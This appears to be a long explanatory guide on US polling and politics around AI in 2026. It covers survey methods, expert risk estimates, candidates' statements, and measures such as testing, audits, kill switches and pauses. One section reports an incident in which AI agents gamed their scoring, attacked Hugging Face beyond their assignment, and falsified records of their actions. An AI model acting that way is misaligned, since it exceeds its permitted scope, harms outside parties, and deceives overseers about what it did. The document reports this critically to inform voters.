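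When a question is only about AI, voters can call it urgent without weighing it against other issues. Cygnal asked voters to choose among issues. Suppose a voter rates the urgency of issues from 0 to 10 and gives inflation 10, health care 9 and AI 8. That voter would be among the 77% in Fox's poll who called AI urgent, but would name inflation in Cygnal's. If every voter gave the same scores, AI would get 100% in Fox's poll and 0% in Cygnal's.

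An issue also needs a difference between the candidates before it can decide a vote. Someone who is terrified of AI but trusts neither party to handle it, like many of the 39% in the AP-NORC poll, will have to choose on other grounds. A ballot measure on data centers removes both obstacles, since it has no candidates and no competing issues. That helps explain how the side opposing data centers could win 40 of 41 local contests on the day when AI drove 1% of votes. (The places that held such votes were also, presumably, the places where people were angriest.)

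An issue can become more important to voters while still ranking low. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in March, but found that it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. The firm used maxdiff, a method in which people see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important. After many rounds, the pollster can rank the whole list. People find this easier than sorting 40 items at once, and they can't call everything important.

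In a poll on technology by Third Way, a center-left think tank, voters worried most about threats to their families, finances and personal information, and less about the pace of AI development. A father who names "keeping kids safe online" as his top issue may be thinking of a chatbot, and a worker who names "jobs" may be thinking of an AI agent. A pollster would probably label neither answer as AI, so the 1% figure could understate how much AI affected votes. Pollsters could find out by asking people what they had in mind.

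### Three polls in one month

In March 2026 three pollsters asked Americans about data centers and seemed to get different answers. Gallup found that 71% opposed AI data centers in their area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center found that 49% opposed new data centers nearby, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Verasight gave people reasons to limit data centers (electricity, land and water) and reasons to welcome them (jobs and investment), and 53% chose to limit them, according to its *More Americans want to limit AI data centers than welcome them* (2026).

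| What the question was about | Against | For | Neither | Against, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers in your area (Gallup) | 71% | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| New data centers in your area (Annenberg) | 49% | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Limit or welcome AI data centers, with reasons | 53% | 25% | 22% | 68% |

The last column shows that in all three polls, about seven in ten of the people who took a side were against data centers. The polls differ in how many people took a side, which depends heavily on whether "not sure" or "neither" is an easy answer to give. Roughly a quarter of the public seems to have given an opinion when Gallup asked for one but chosen "not sure" or "neither" when another poll made that easy.

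Comparing figures from different pollsters can therefore show a trend in the wrong direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center polled again four months later and found 61% opposed, up 12 points. A reporter who compared this 61% with Gallup's 71% from March would have reported that opposition was falling.

Even when a poll result is steady, people may be reacting to something other than what the question asks about. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills in a randomized experiment with 1,991 adults. People seemed to judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but data centers as part of the AI industry. Buchanan heard something similar in focus groups, where people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. If a county official assumes that "71%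 opposed" reflects complaints about noise and water, fixing both may not reduce the opposition.

### Compared with what?

Support for a policy also depends on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested this in June with 1,007 likely voters. The institute, which campaigns for AI safety, used forced-choice questions, in which people pick between two positions instead of approving or disapproving of one.

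Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to an outright ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. A campaigner could therefore truthfully put support for a ban at 63%, and an industry lobbyist could put it at 21%. About two in five voters seem to want a ban only if the alternative is no regulation. Some of the gap may come from the word "temporary," which would make a ban easier to accept.

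The institute's data center questions are a cleaner test, because the wording of the ban stayed the same. Fifty-seven percent of respondents chose the ban over a local data center with no AI-specific rules. When the data center came with safeguards, 38% chose the ban and 47% preferred to let it be built. The institute's announcement, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), calls this "majority support," but 47% is not a majority.

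Readers have reason to discount the institute's largest margin, 78% for standards and 8% for no regulation. The question tied the standards to specific, frightening purposes, such as preventing AI from creating bioweapons, and the other option put all responsibility on the users of AI. Most opponents of new rules would say that existing law already makes companies liable for harm, but the question didn't offer that position. The sample also came from volunteer panels. The institute deserves credit for asking about federal oversight in eight ways and publishing the range of results, from 59% to 78%.

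It also asked a good question about state laws, with more than two possible answers. Half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, 20% would let them do so indefinitely, and 16% would bar them. The yes-or-no question "Should states be allowed to regulate AI?" would have combined the first two groups.

A conjoint experiment also makes people weigh one thing against another, by having them choose between packages whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. A proposal could put safety or innovation first, leave control to governments or companies, and work nationally or internationally. Because the features vary independently,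 the researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, roughly 56% to 44%. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was strong in the United States and weakest in China and India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

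When Fox News asked directly about priorities for regulation, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation. That gap is 61 points, compared with 12 in the conjoint experiment, and the difference is partly arithmetic. If the experiment's features were drawn entirely at random, half of the pairs would have had the same objective on both sides, and the split among the other pairs would have been nearer 62% to 38%. Differences in country and wording account for some of the remaining difference. A direct question also makes the respectable answer obvious, and few people will tell an interviewer that they would put innovation above protecting the public. Choosing against safety is less embarrassing in a conjoint experiment, where it is one feature among three. The smaller gap is probably the better guide to what people would accept in a real bill, which also has many features.

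The two methods give similar results where people have no strong leaning. Fox found voters split 51% to 49% on whether the country should coordinate AI rules with other countries or act alone, and Americans in the conjoint experiment also showed no clear preference.

Support for slowing AI down depends especially heavily on the alternative a poll offers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them endorsed both slow development and no development. They may simply have meant "be careful." The phrase "until safety is proven" also leaves open who would judge the proof, how long that might take, and what happens if other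 countries carry on, so a voter who pictures a three-month pause and one who pictures a thirty-year pause can both say yes.

### Agreement bias and instant opinions

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, to be polite or to finish sooner. Pollsters call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It affects questions of the form "Do you agree or disagree that...?", including the one Lundgren and Tallberg used to measure general support for regulation. The highest figures in the AI Policy Institute's poll also come from such questions: 86% agreed that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch, and 82% that a company should have to prove it can control an AI smarter than people before building one.

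A pollster can measure the bias toward agreeing by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 86% of one half agree that an off switch should be mandatory, and 24% of the other half agree that companies should be free to build without one. If everyone answered on substance alone, the second figure could not exceed 14%. The extra ten points suggest that some people are agreeing out of habit. A fairer estimate of support is 81%, the average of the 86% and the 76% who rejected the opposite statement. The off switch would still be very popular, but on a closer question a five-point error could make a minority look like a majority.

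Forced choices reduce this problem but worsen another, because they pressure people who have no opinion to give one. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that in the summer of 2025, 31% of adults, and 46% of independents, had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. These people will still answer a question about AI policy, using whatever information the question contains.

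The way a poll defines superintelligence may affect how voters answer. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI that outdoes people at almost everything, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control of it. The poll needed a definition because many voters would not have known the term. But a machine that excels at strategy and persuasion sounds like an adversary, and one that excels at medicine and engineering might have drawn less opposition. The pollster could have given each definition to half the sample and compared the results.

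Instant opinions show how people are likely to react when they first hear of a proposal, which is useful to a campaign, but they are a poor guide to what people will think after six months of advertisements from both sides. Asking the same people again a month later helps to distinguish instant opinions from lasting ones, as does following up with "How sure are you?"

### Hearing the arguments first

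The Maryland program tries to find out what people think after they learn about a subject. Its survey of 1,202 adults, which took about 20 minutes, explained what AI does and described its benefits and dangers. It then presented a proposal to require tests before companies or agencies could use new AI programs for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. An AI program that failed would not be approved for general use.

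People then read and rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation. The first argument in favor was a comparison between AI and new drugs, which the government already tests, and 83% found it convincing. The first argument against was that testing would slow innovation and raise prices, and 60% found it convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing. The most successful objection, at 69%, was that federal officials could insert their own political bias into the tests.

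The survey asked respondents for their verdict only after all this, and 79% favored the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. On a 0-to-10 acceptability scale, 70% rated it above the midpoint. Among independents, who had heard the least about AI, 63% were in favor.

This is better evidence than answers to a one-line question, because supporters had already seen the best-known objections. But everyone read the arguments, so without a second group that answered without reading them, the survey can't show whether they changed anyone's mind. The proposal also concerns programs that make decisions about loans and jobs, so the 79% isn't evidence of support for testing frontier models for catastrophic risk.

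In deliberative polling, organizers survey a random sample, bring the participants together for a day or more to discuss balanced briefing papers in small groups and question experts from both sides, then survey them again. The change in their answers shows how information and discussion affected their views. The method is expensive, and it measures what the public would think after studying the issue, whereas candidates face voters who mostly have not. It would suit a question such as how long a pause in AI development should last, where most people start with no view and the details matter.

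### Six questions for a voter

A pollster could ask voters in a Senate race these questions, in this order. Voters can also answer them on their own, preferably in writing and before looking up the candidates' views.

1. "Which issue will matter most when you choose a senator, and which will come second?" This has to come before any mention of AI, because ten minutes of questions about AI will make it seem more important. If the answer is something like jobs or children's safety, the interviewer asks what the voter has in mind.

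2. "Over the next ten years, do you expect AI to do more good than harm, more harm than good, or about as much of each, or haven't you thought about it enough to say?" The follow-up is, "What good or harm were you thinking of?" It separates a person worried about electricity bills from one worried about extinction.

3. "What should Congress do about the most powerful AI models? It could rely on existing law, which lets people sue if a model harms them. It could require each model to pass independent safety tests before release. Or it could stop companies from building more powerful models for now. Which would you choose first, and which second?" The pollster should shuffle the order and accept "not sure." The second choice shows whether a vote for a ban is really a vote against doing nothing.

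4. "Would you still choose that if it had a serious cost?" Each option needs its own price. Voters who chose tests say how long a delay they would accept for new AI tools, including some that help doctors: none, three months, a year or longer. Those who chose existing law say whether they would keep to it after an untested model had helped criminals shut down a local hospital for a week. Those who chose a stop say whether they would want it even if Chinese companies took the lead.

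5. "Suppose one candidate agrees with you on the issue you named first but would vote against your choice on AI. The other would vote for your choice on AI but disagrees with you on that first issue. Whom would you vote for?" This measures salience as a decision between two people, which is what the voter will actually face. A voter who named AI first can use the second issue instead.

6. "What could happen in the next two years that would change your answer about what Congress should do?" Good answers name something the voter would notice, such as a major attack by AI agents, or two years of stronger models without one. "Nothing" is also informative. It suggests that the answer rests on a value, such as distrust of government or of large companies, and that new evidence about AI is unlikely to move it.

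## Catastrophic risk: what a candidate believes

A president or senator may have to respond to an AI emergency that lawmakers did not anticipate. Their response will depend partly on what they think could happen, so it is worth asking candidates about their beliefs as well as their policies. Herd (2026) argues in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that voters should choose a president from either party who sincerely fears an AI catastrophe, because the executive branch can slow AI companies down without waiting for Congress. One reader replied that politicians hear from so many groups with urgent causes that they learn to tune them out. If that is right, it is worth identifying the few who have taken the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously.

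### Four kinds of catastrophe

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People use AI to do harm on purpose | Terrorists get a model's help in making a virus |
| Accident | AI makes a mistake in a job that people gave it | A faulty agent cuts off a region's electricity in midwinter |
| Loss of control | AI acts against people's intentions and they can't correct or stop it | Agents copy themselves onto computers around the world faster than anyone can remove them |
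| Extreme concentration of power | AI lets a small group rule without needing other people's cooperation | A government replaces its soldiers with machines that never refuse an order |

A candidate may fear one of these risks and dismiss another, and the remedies differ. Checking who orders synthetic DNA makes it harder for terrorists to build a virus, but does nothing about AI agents that copy themselves. Putting every frontier model under one federal office might prevent misuse but also make it easier for a future president to seize power.

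The word "existential," which strictly means threatening human survival, often hides these differences. Before Michigan's Senate primary, a Presbyterian minister told Mallory McMorrow that "the greatest replacement is artificial intelligence" and asked whether McMorrow took money from billionaires who wanted to control the country. McMorrow replied with her plans on job losses and AI safety. She later told a reporter that the minister saw an "existential threat," according to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* The minister's question was mostly about power and money, so a plan to test models for dangerous abilities may not have been what she wanted.

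### The Hugging Face break-in

Any candidate who talks about losing control of AI should be able to discuss what happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use.

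OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

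Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI mainly blamed an internal prototype it had never intended to release.

The investigation focused on about a week of activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version. The investigators also had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents they considered often unreliable. The exact numbers could therefore be off, but the main facts are more secure, since OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate its own failure. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

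### The argument for acting now

The case for government action against loss of control has five premises.

1. AI systems will become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. Some of them may act against the intentions of the people who build and use them.
3. Developers may not notice this in time, or may be unable to correct it.
4. The harm could be very large.
5. Government action would make that harm less likely.

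Someone who worries only about bioterrorism can replace premises 2 and 3 with the claim that some people want to kill on a large scale and that developers can't reliably keep them from using a capable model. So a candidate can find the idea of rebellious machines silly and still want government action.

The best objection about capability is that AI isn't advanced enough yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. A system that could do so would have to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does and resisting shutdown. Dario Amodei replies that the gap is closing quickly, which is why his September warning looked only six to twelve months ahead. Even if he is wrong by several years, a senator elected in 2026 would still be in office.

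President Trump rejects the idea that AI would turn against people. He told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over," as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. A more careful objection is that the agents in July were cheating to get a good test score, which is far from rebellion. But a system can be dangerous without hating anyone. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company over something as trivial as a test score, and they might do worse if their goal required it.

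After the break-in, OpenAI investigated, brought in outsiders and began repairing its safeguards, as an airline might after a crash. This approach works if developers discover failures while they are still small. But the agents were already tampering with their own records in July, and more capable agents would presumably be better at avoiding detection.

Some forecasters expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into protecting people before anything kills a large part of humanity. Others reply that fast progress leaves governments less time to respond. The break-in provides limited and mixed evidence, since many proposals followed it but Congress passed no law before the midterms.

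The premise that government action would help has critics in both parties, among them Vice President Vance with his suspicion of a "Trojan horse." Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares some of that suspicion from the left, warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed. Noah's position is also the best reply to Vance's. If companies might write the rules to suit themselves, that is a reason to have someone else write them. (Trump's other objection, that rules would help China, is a separate argument about national security.)

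A candidate doesn't have to be certain of any of these premises. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, gives a very large harm a 41% chance, while someone who gives each of them 30% gives it 0.8%. Both might tell an interviewer that a catastrophe is "possible," although one thinks it is about fifty times as likely as the other does.

### How likely the specialists think it is

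People in the AI industry call their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Scribner collected several of these estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Amodei between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, recently said 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." The numbers are hard to compare because some of them may mean extinction by "doom" and others the collapse of civilization.

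Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a more specific estimate in September. He put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years without proper safeguards at 10%, though he said the current risk is low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). A candidate who quotes the 10% should also say that it assumes a lack of proper safeguards. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term."

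People who volunteer an estimate may be unusually worried or unusually confident, so a survey that asks everyone the same question is better. The newest large one is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, just before the break-in, the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

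| AI progress by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Another group of experts, surveyed by MIT and the University of Queensland, put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. The definition of catastrophe was presumably much broader. A campaign could quote either 0.08% or 21.5% as an expert estimate for nearly the same period.

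The institute also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) gave it 70%, and the public gave it 35%. Experts and superforecasters both said that if such a disaster happens, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance it will happen by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives an overall chance of roughly 16% to 18% by 2031 and 31% to 35% by 2035, and the term of a senator elected in 2026 ends between those dates.

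Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and they mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Candidates who talk only about terrorists and rogue machines may be neglecting infrastructure accidents, which forecasters find easier to imagine.

Concentration of power is harder to measure, but the institute asked a related question about whether large democracies will become authoritarian. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects little change.

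### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that, over a six-year term, AI will cause an event that kills a million people. One million divided by 200 is 5,000 expected deaths. That is an average across possible outcomes, and the actual toll would be either zero or a million. In 199 cases out of 200 the event doesn't happen, and anyone who spent money to prevent it looks foolish.

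Suppose a law would cost $2 billion and cut that chance by a fifth. It would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, at a cost of $2 million each. A senator who would spend up to $10 million to save one life on the highways should vote for it. At $10 million per life, the law would be worth its cost even if the chance of the event were 1 in 1,000.

Hinton, who gave a figure himself, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess." Past accuracy doesn't settle whom to trust either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict long-term risks, along with nearer events that could be checked. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The institute acknowledged in *What did forecasters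 get right and wrong* that it is still unknown whether people who predict the next few years well also predict the distant future well.

The reply is that the senator only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 1 in 1,000. Someone unsure whether the chance is 1 in 200 or 1 in 20 would vote the same way with either estimate. Voting no also relies on a guess that the chance is low or that the law wouldn't reduce it.

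This reply works only up to a point. The claim that a law would cut the risk by a fifth is as much of a guess as the risk itself. And if an invented 1 in 1,000 chance were enough to justify spending $2 billion, Congress could justify spending the whole budget on invented risks. Candidates should therefore be able to point to evidence that the steps leading to a catastrophe can happen. The break-in is fairly good evidence that agents can act against their developer's intentions without the developer noticing, but much weaker evidence that they could kill a million people.

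### What politicians have said

Trump's hoax posts covered the destruction of humanity "and all other things bad." His adviser David Sacks attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Two weeks after the posts, Trump announced a voluntary accord with technology leaders. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But ABC News reported that on the day of the posts, Trump also said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. In June the government had suspended foreigners' access to two of the company's models. The government seems to have little reason to restrict a harmless model, so Republicans who agree with the president could be asked what the June order was meant to prevent.

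Vance concedes more, since in September he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address AI's risks and keep the country ahead of China (IANS, 2026, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*). By the end of the month, he was praising cooperation with AI companies as better than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An interviewer should ask him which risks he had in mind.

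Among Democrats, Senator Jon Ossoff has been clearest about misuse. In his September rally speech, he called to "fortify the nation against bioterrorism," and a reader commenting on Herd's essay credited him with pressing the White House to require screening of DNA orders. The inspectors he wanted in AI laboratories could also help guard against loss of control, but a listener couldn't tell how much he fears that. Senator Ruben Gallego has expressed that fear more clearly. Colvin quoted his worry about a technology that could destroy humanity and "could be controlled by not humans."

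The same reader describes Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as supporting a ban on data center construction until Congress passes a long list of protections, and as seeing AI as a bubble and another case of corporate power. A forum comment is thin evidence of her views, and she should have the chance to answer for herself. But the two positions are consistent, since someone can favor very strict limits on AI without expecting it to become powerful. That person might then agree to lift the limits in exchange for protections that do nothing about catastrophe. The reader also says that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said almost nothing about AI, so his answer to even a basic question would be informative.

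### Three questions about catastrophe

"Which of these worries you most: terrorists using AI, a disastrous mistake by AI, people losing control of AI, or a small group using AI to take power? Which worries you least?"

A worried candidate should choose one of the four risks and describe how it could happen, in enough detail for a listener to identify which step a law would block. A candidate who chooses terrorism might say that a model could help with laboratory work that now takes years of training. "All of them" is a weak answer unless the candidate ranks them. A skeptic can fairly say that none of the four is a serious worry, but should still say which is the least far-fetched and at which step it would fail. Vance, for instance, might say that he worries most about a few large companies gaining too much power, which would fit his complaint about their calls for regulation.

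"During the term you're running for, how likely is it that AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people? What about one that kills a million?"

Few politicians will give a percentage, so the interviewer can offer a choice of about 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, or less. Asking about both sizes of disaster keeps the candidate from answering a question about mass death by talking about car crashes. A candidate who puts the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 10 should be able to describe how that would happen. A skeptic who says "less than 1 in 1,000" has given a clear answer, and the interviewer can ask why the candidate is more confident than many of the people who build AI. If either candidate says that nobody knows, the interviewer can ask whether the chance is high enough to justify spending money now.

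"What evidence would make you change your mind?"

This is difficult even for specialists. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics to find out what drove their disagreement. A politician can't do that in a minute, but can name an event that might happen during the term.

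A worried candidate might say, "If outside investigators had full access to the strongest models for two years and found no agents deceiving their developers, I'd worry much less." A skeptic might say, "If a company tried to shut down its agents and they were still running a week later, I'd vote for new rules." The skeptic should also explain why the Hugging Face break-in wasn't enough to change their mind. One reasonable answer is that the agents did little lasting damage and OpenAI could still stop them, from which voters could infer what kind of incident would be enough.

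## Testing, shutdown and pauses: what a candidate would require

A law requiring companies to test models before release would not have covered the prototype that OpenAI mainly blamed for the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. So a candidate who responds to the break-in by calling for "testing" still has to say when the tests would happen, who would run them and what would happen if a model failed.

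### Ten measures

| Measure | Who acts | What triggers it | How others can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The company, with government help if it wants | The company's own choice | Mostly they can't | Companies that most need tests can refuse |
| Mandatory testing | A public office, or testers it approves | A model reaches a set level of ability or computing power | The office sees the results and can fine a company that skips the tests | Useful products arrive later |
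| Company audit | A firm the company hires | A date on the calendar | They read the auditor's report | Fees, and false confidence if the audit is narrow |
| Government inspection | Officials with a legal right to enter | A schedule, a tip or a suspicion | Inspectors look for themselves | Expert staff, and a risk of leaked secrets |
| Incident reporting | The company | Something goes wrong | Victims and whistleblowers reveal what the company left out | Companies may look less hard for trouble |
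| Shutdown requirement | The company builds the switch, and an official may order its use | An AI system gets out of control | Drills | Hospitals and others suddenly lose a service |
| Pause in training | Government, or companies by agreement | A date or a warning sign | Inspectors monitor large data centers | Later benefits, and rivals may catch up |
| Pause in release | Government or the company | Often a failed test | Customers can see what is on sale | Customers wait while the company may still use the model |
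| Construction moratorium | A town, a state or Congress | A vote | Anyone can see a building site | Lost construction jobs and tax revenue |
| Treaty | Several governments | Enough countries join | Inspectors from other countries | Years of talks, and rivals see secrets |

People often confuse tests with audits. Testers examine the model, for instance by asking it for help with a virus or letting it attack a practice network, while auditors check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether anyone acted on the results. Auditors see only what their contract with the company allows, but a government inspector can demand more.

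Incident reporting works only if the company notices the incident, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

A law that requires a shutdown switch also has to specify who can order the company to use it. Even a perfect switch works only on computers the company controls, so it would not stop agents that had copied themselves to other computers or a model the company had published for anyone to download.

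During a pause in release, a company can still use its new model internally, perhaps to write the code for the next one, while a pause in training still lets it sell every model it has already trained.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, though the term usually suggests machines far more capable than people.

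Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's short text, which describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

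The monitoring is supposed to begin during training, so it should cover an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's. In that respect, the accord is broader than a law that requires testing before release.

But no law makes the companies keep these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke its promise might conceivably be sued for misleading customers, but only afterwards. Under the accord, companies are supposed to resolve problems promptly, but none of the four layers keeps a model off the market until they do.

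The signers left open whether a law should follow, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility." A candidate who praises the accord could agree with either of them, so an interviewer should ask whether it is a first step toward a law or a reason not to have one.

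Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. A firm could help design a company's safeguards and then audit them, or accept a contract that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the objection is sound, because two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

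On December 3 the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then too. No date is set for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so every company could meet every deadline before any audit is complete.

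Fifteen AI companies made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them the next year (White House, 2024). Anyone who wants to rely on the accord should be able to explain why its promises will do more than the earlier ones.

### Federal testing by invitation

The federal government already offers to test models. Under an order that Trump signed on June 2, companies may give it access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the original proposal allowed 90 days. The White House postponed a May signing ceremony over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness.

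The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency run the program. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order told them to design classified tests of how well models can hack, and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model." A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological virus might not reach that score. Voters can't check whether it would, because the tests are classified.

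The order also expressly disclaims any authority to require a license, permit or advance approval for an AI model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Another firm, Skadden, thinks the program could still become the foundation for stronger oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). That seems plausible, since the hard part of mandatory testing is building good tests and hiring people who can run them, and both would already be in place if Congress later made the tests compulsory.

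### California and Congress

Governor Newsom's September order asks experts to consider a kill switch and independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, but California does not yet require a kill switch. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Rob Reich of Stanford. The advisers are also considering whether to place independent verifiers inside AI companies. These verifiers would see more than a visiting auditor but would probably have less legal power than an inspector.

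One of the advisers, Jason Goldman, said the hard questions include "whether a model can be reliably shut down." If it can't, a law requiring a kill switch would either be unenforceable or keep the model off the market. Candidates who promise a kill switch should say which outcome they would accept.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by mid-September. One of the more ambitious proposals was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. Two House members, one from each party, published it in June as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. According to the accounting firm EY, the draft runs to more than 250 pages and would require frontier developers to undergo outside audits, publish reports on their models and report incidents. It would also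 protect employees who speak up. In exchange, it would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Every unfinished bill expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027. A candidate who said "I support the bill" in 2026 should be asked in 2027 which new bill they support, or which parts of the old one they would keep.

### Pauses the companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, although no law required them to. OpenAI paused some training in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company described a second pause, from September 20 to October 1. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

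Anthropic's pause began without an incident. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30 that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Anthropic decides when to end both pauses, though it gave an approximate date for resuming training and a condition for resuming releases.

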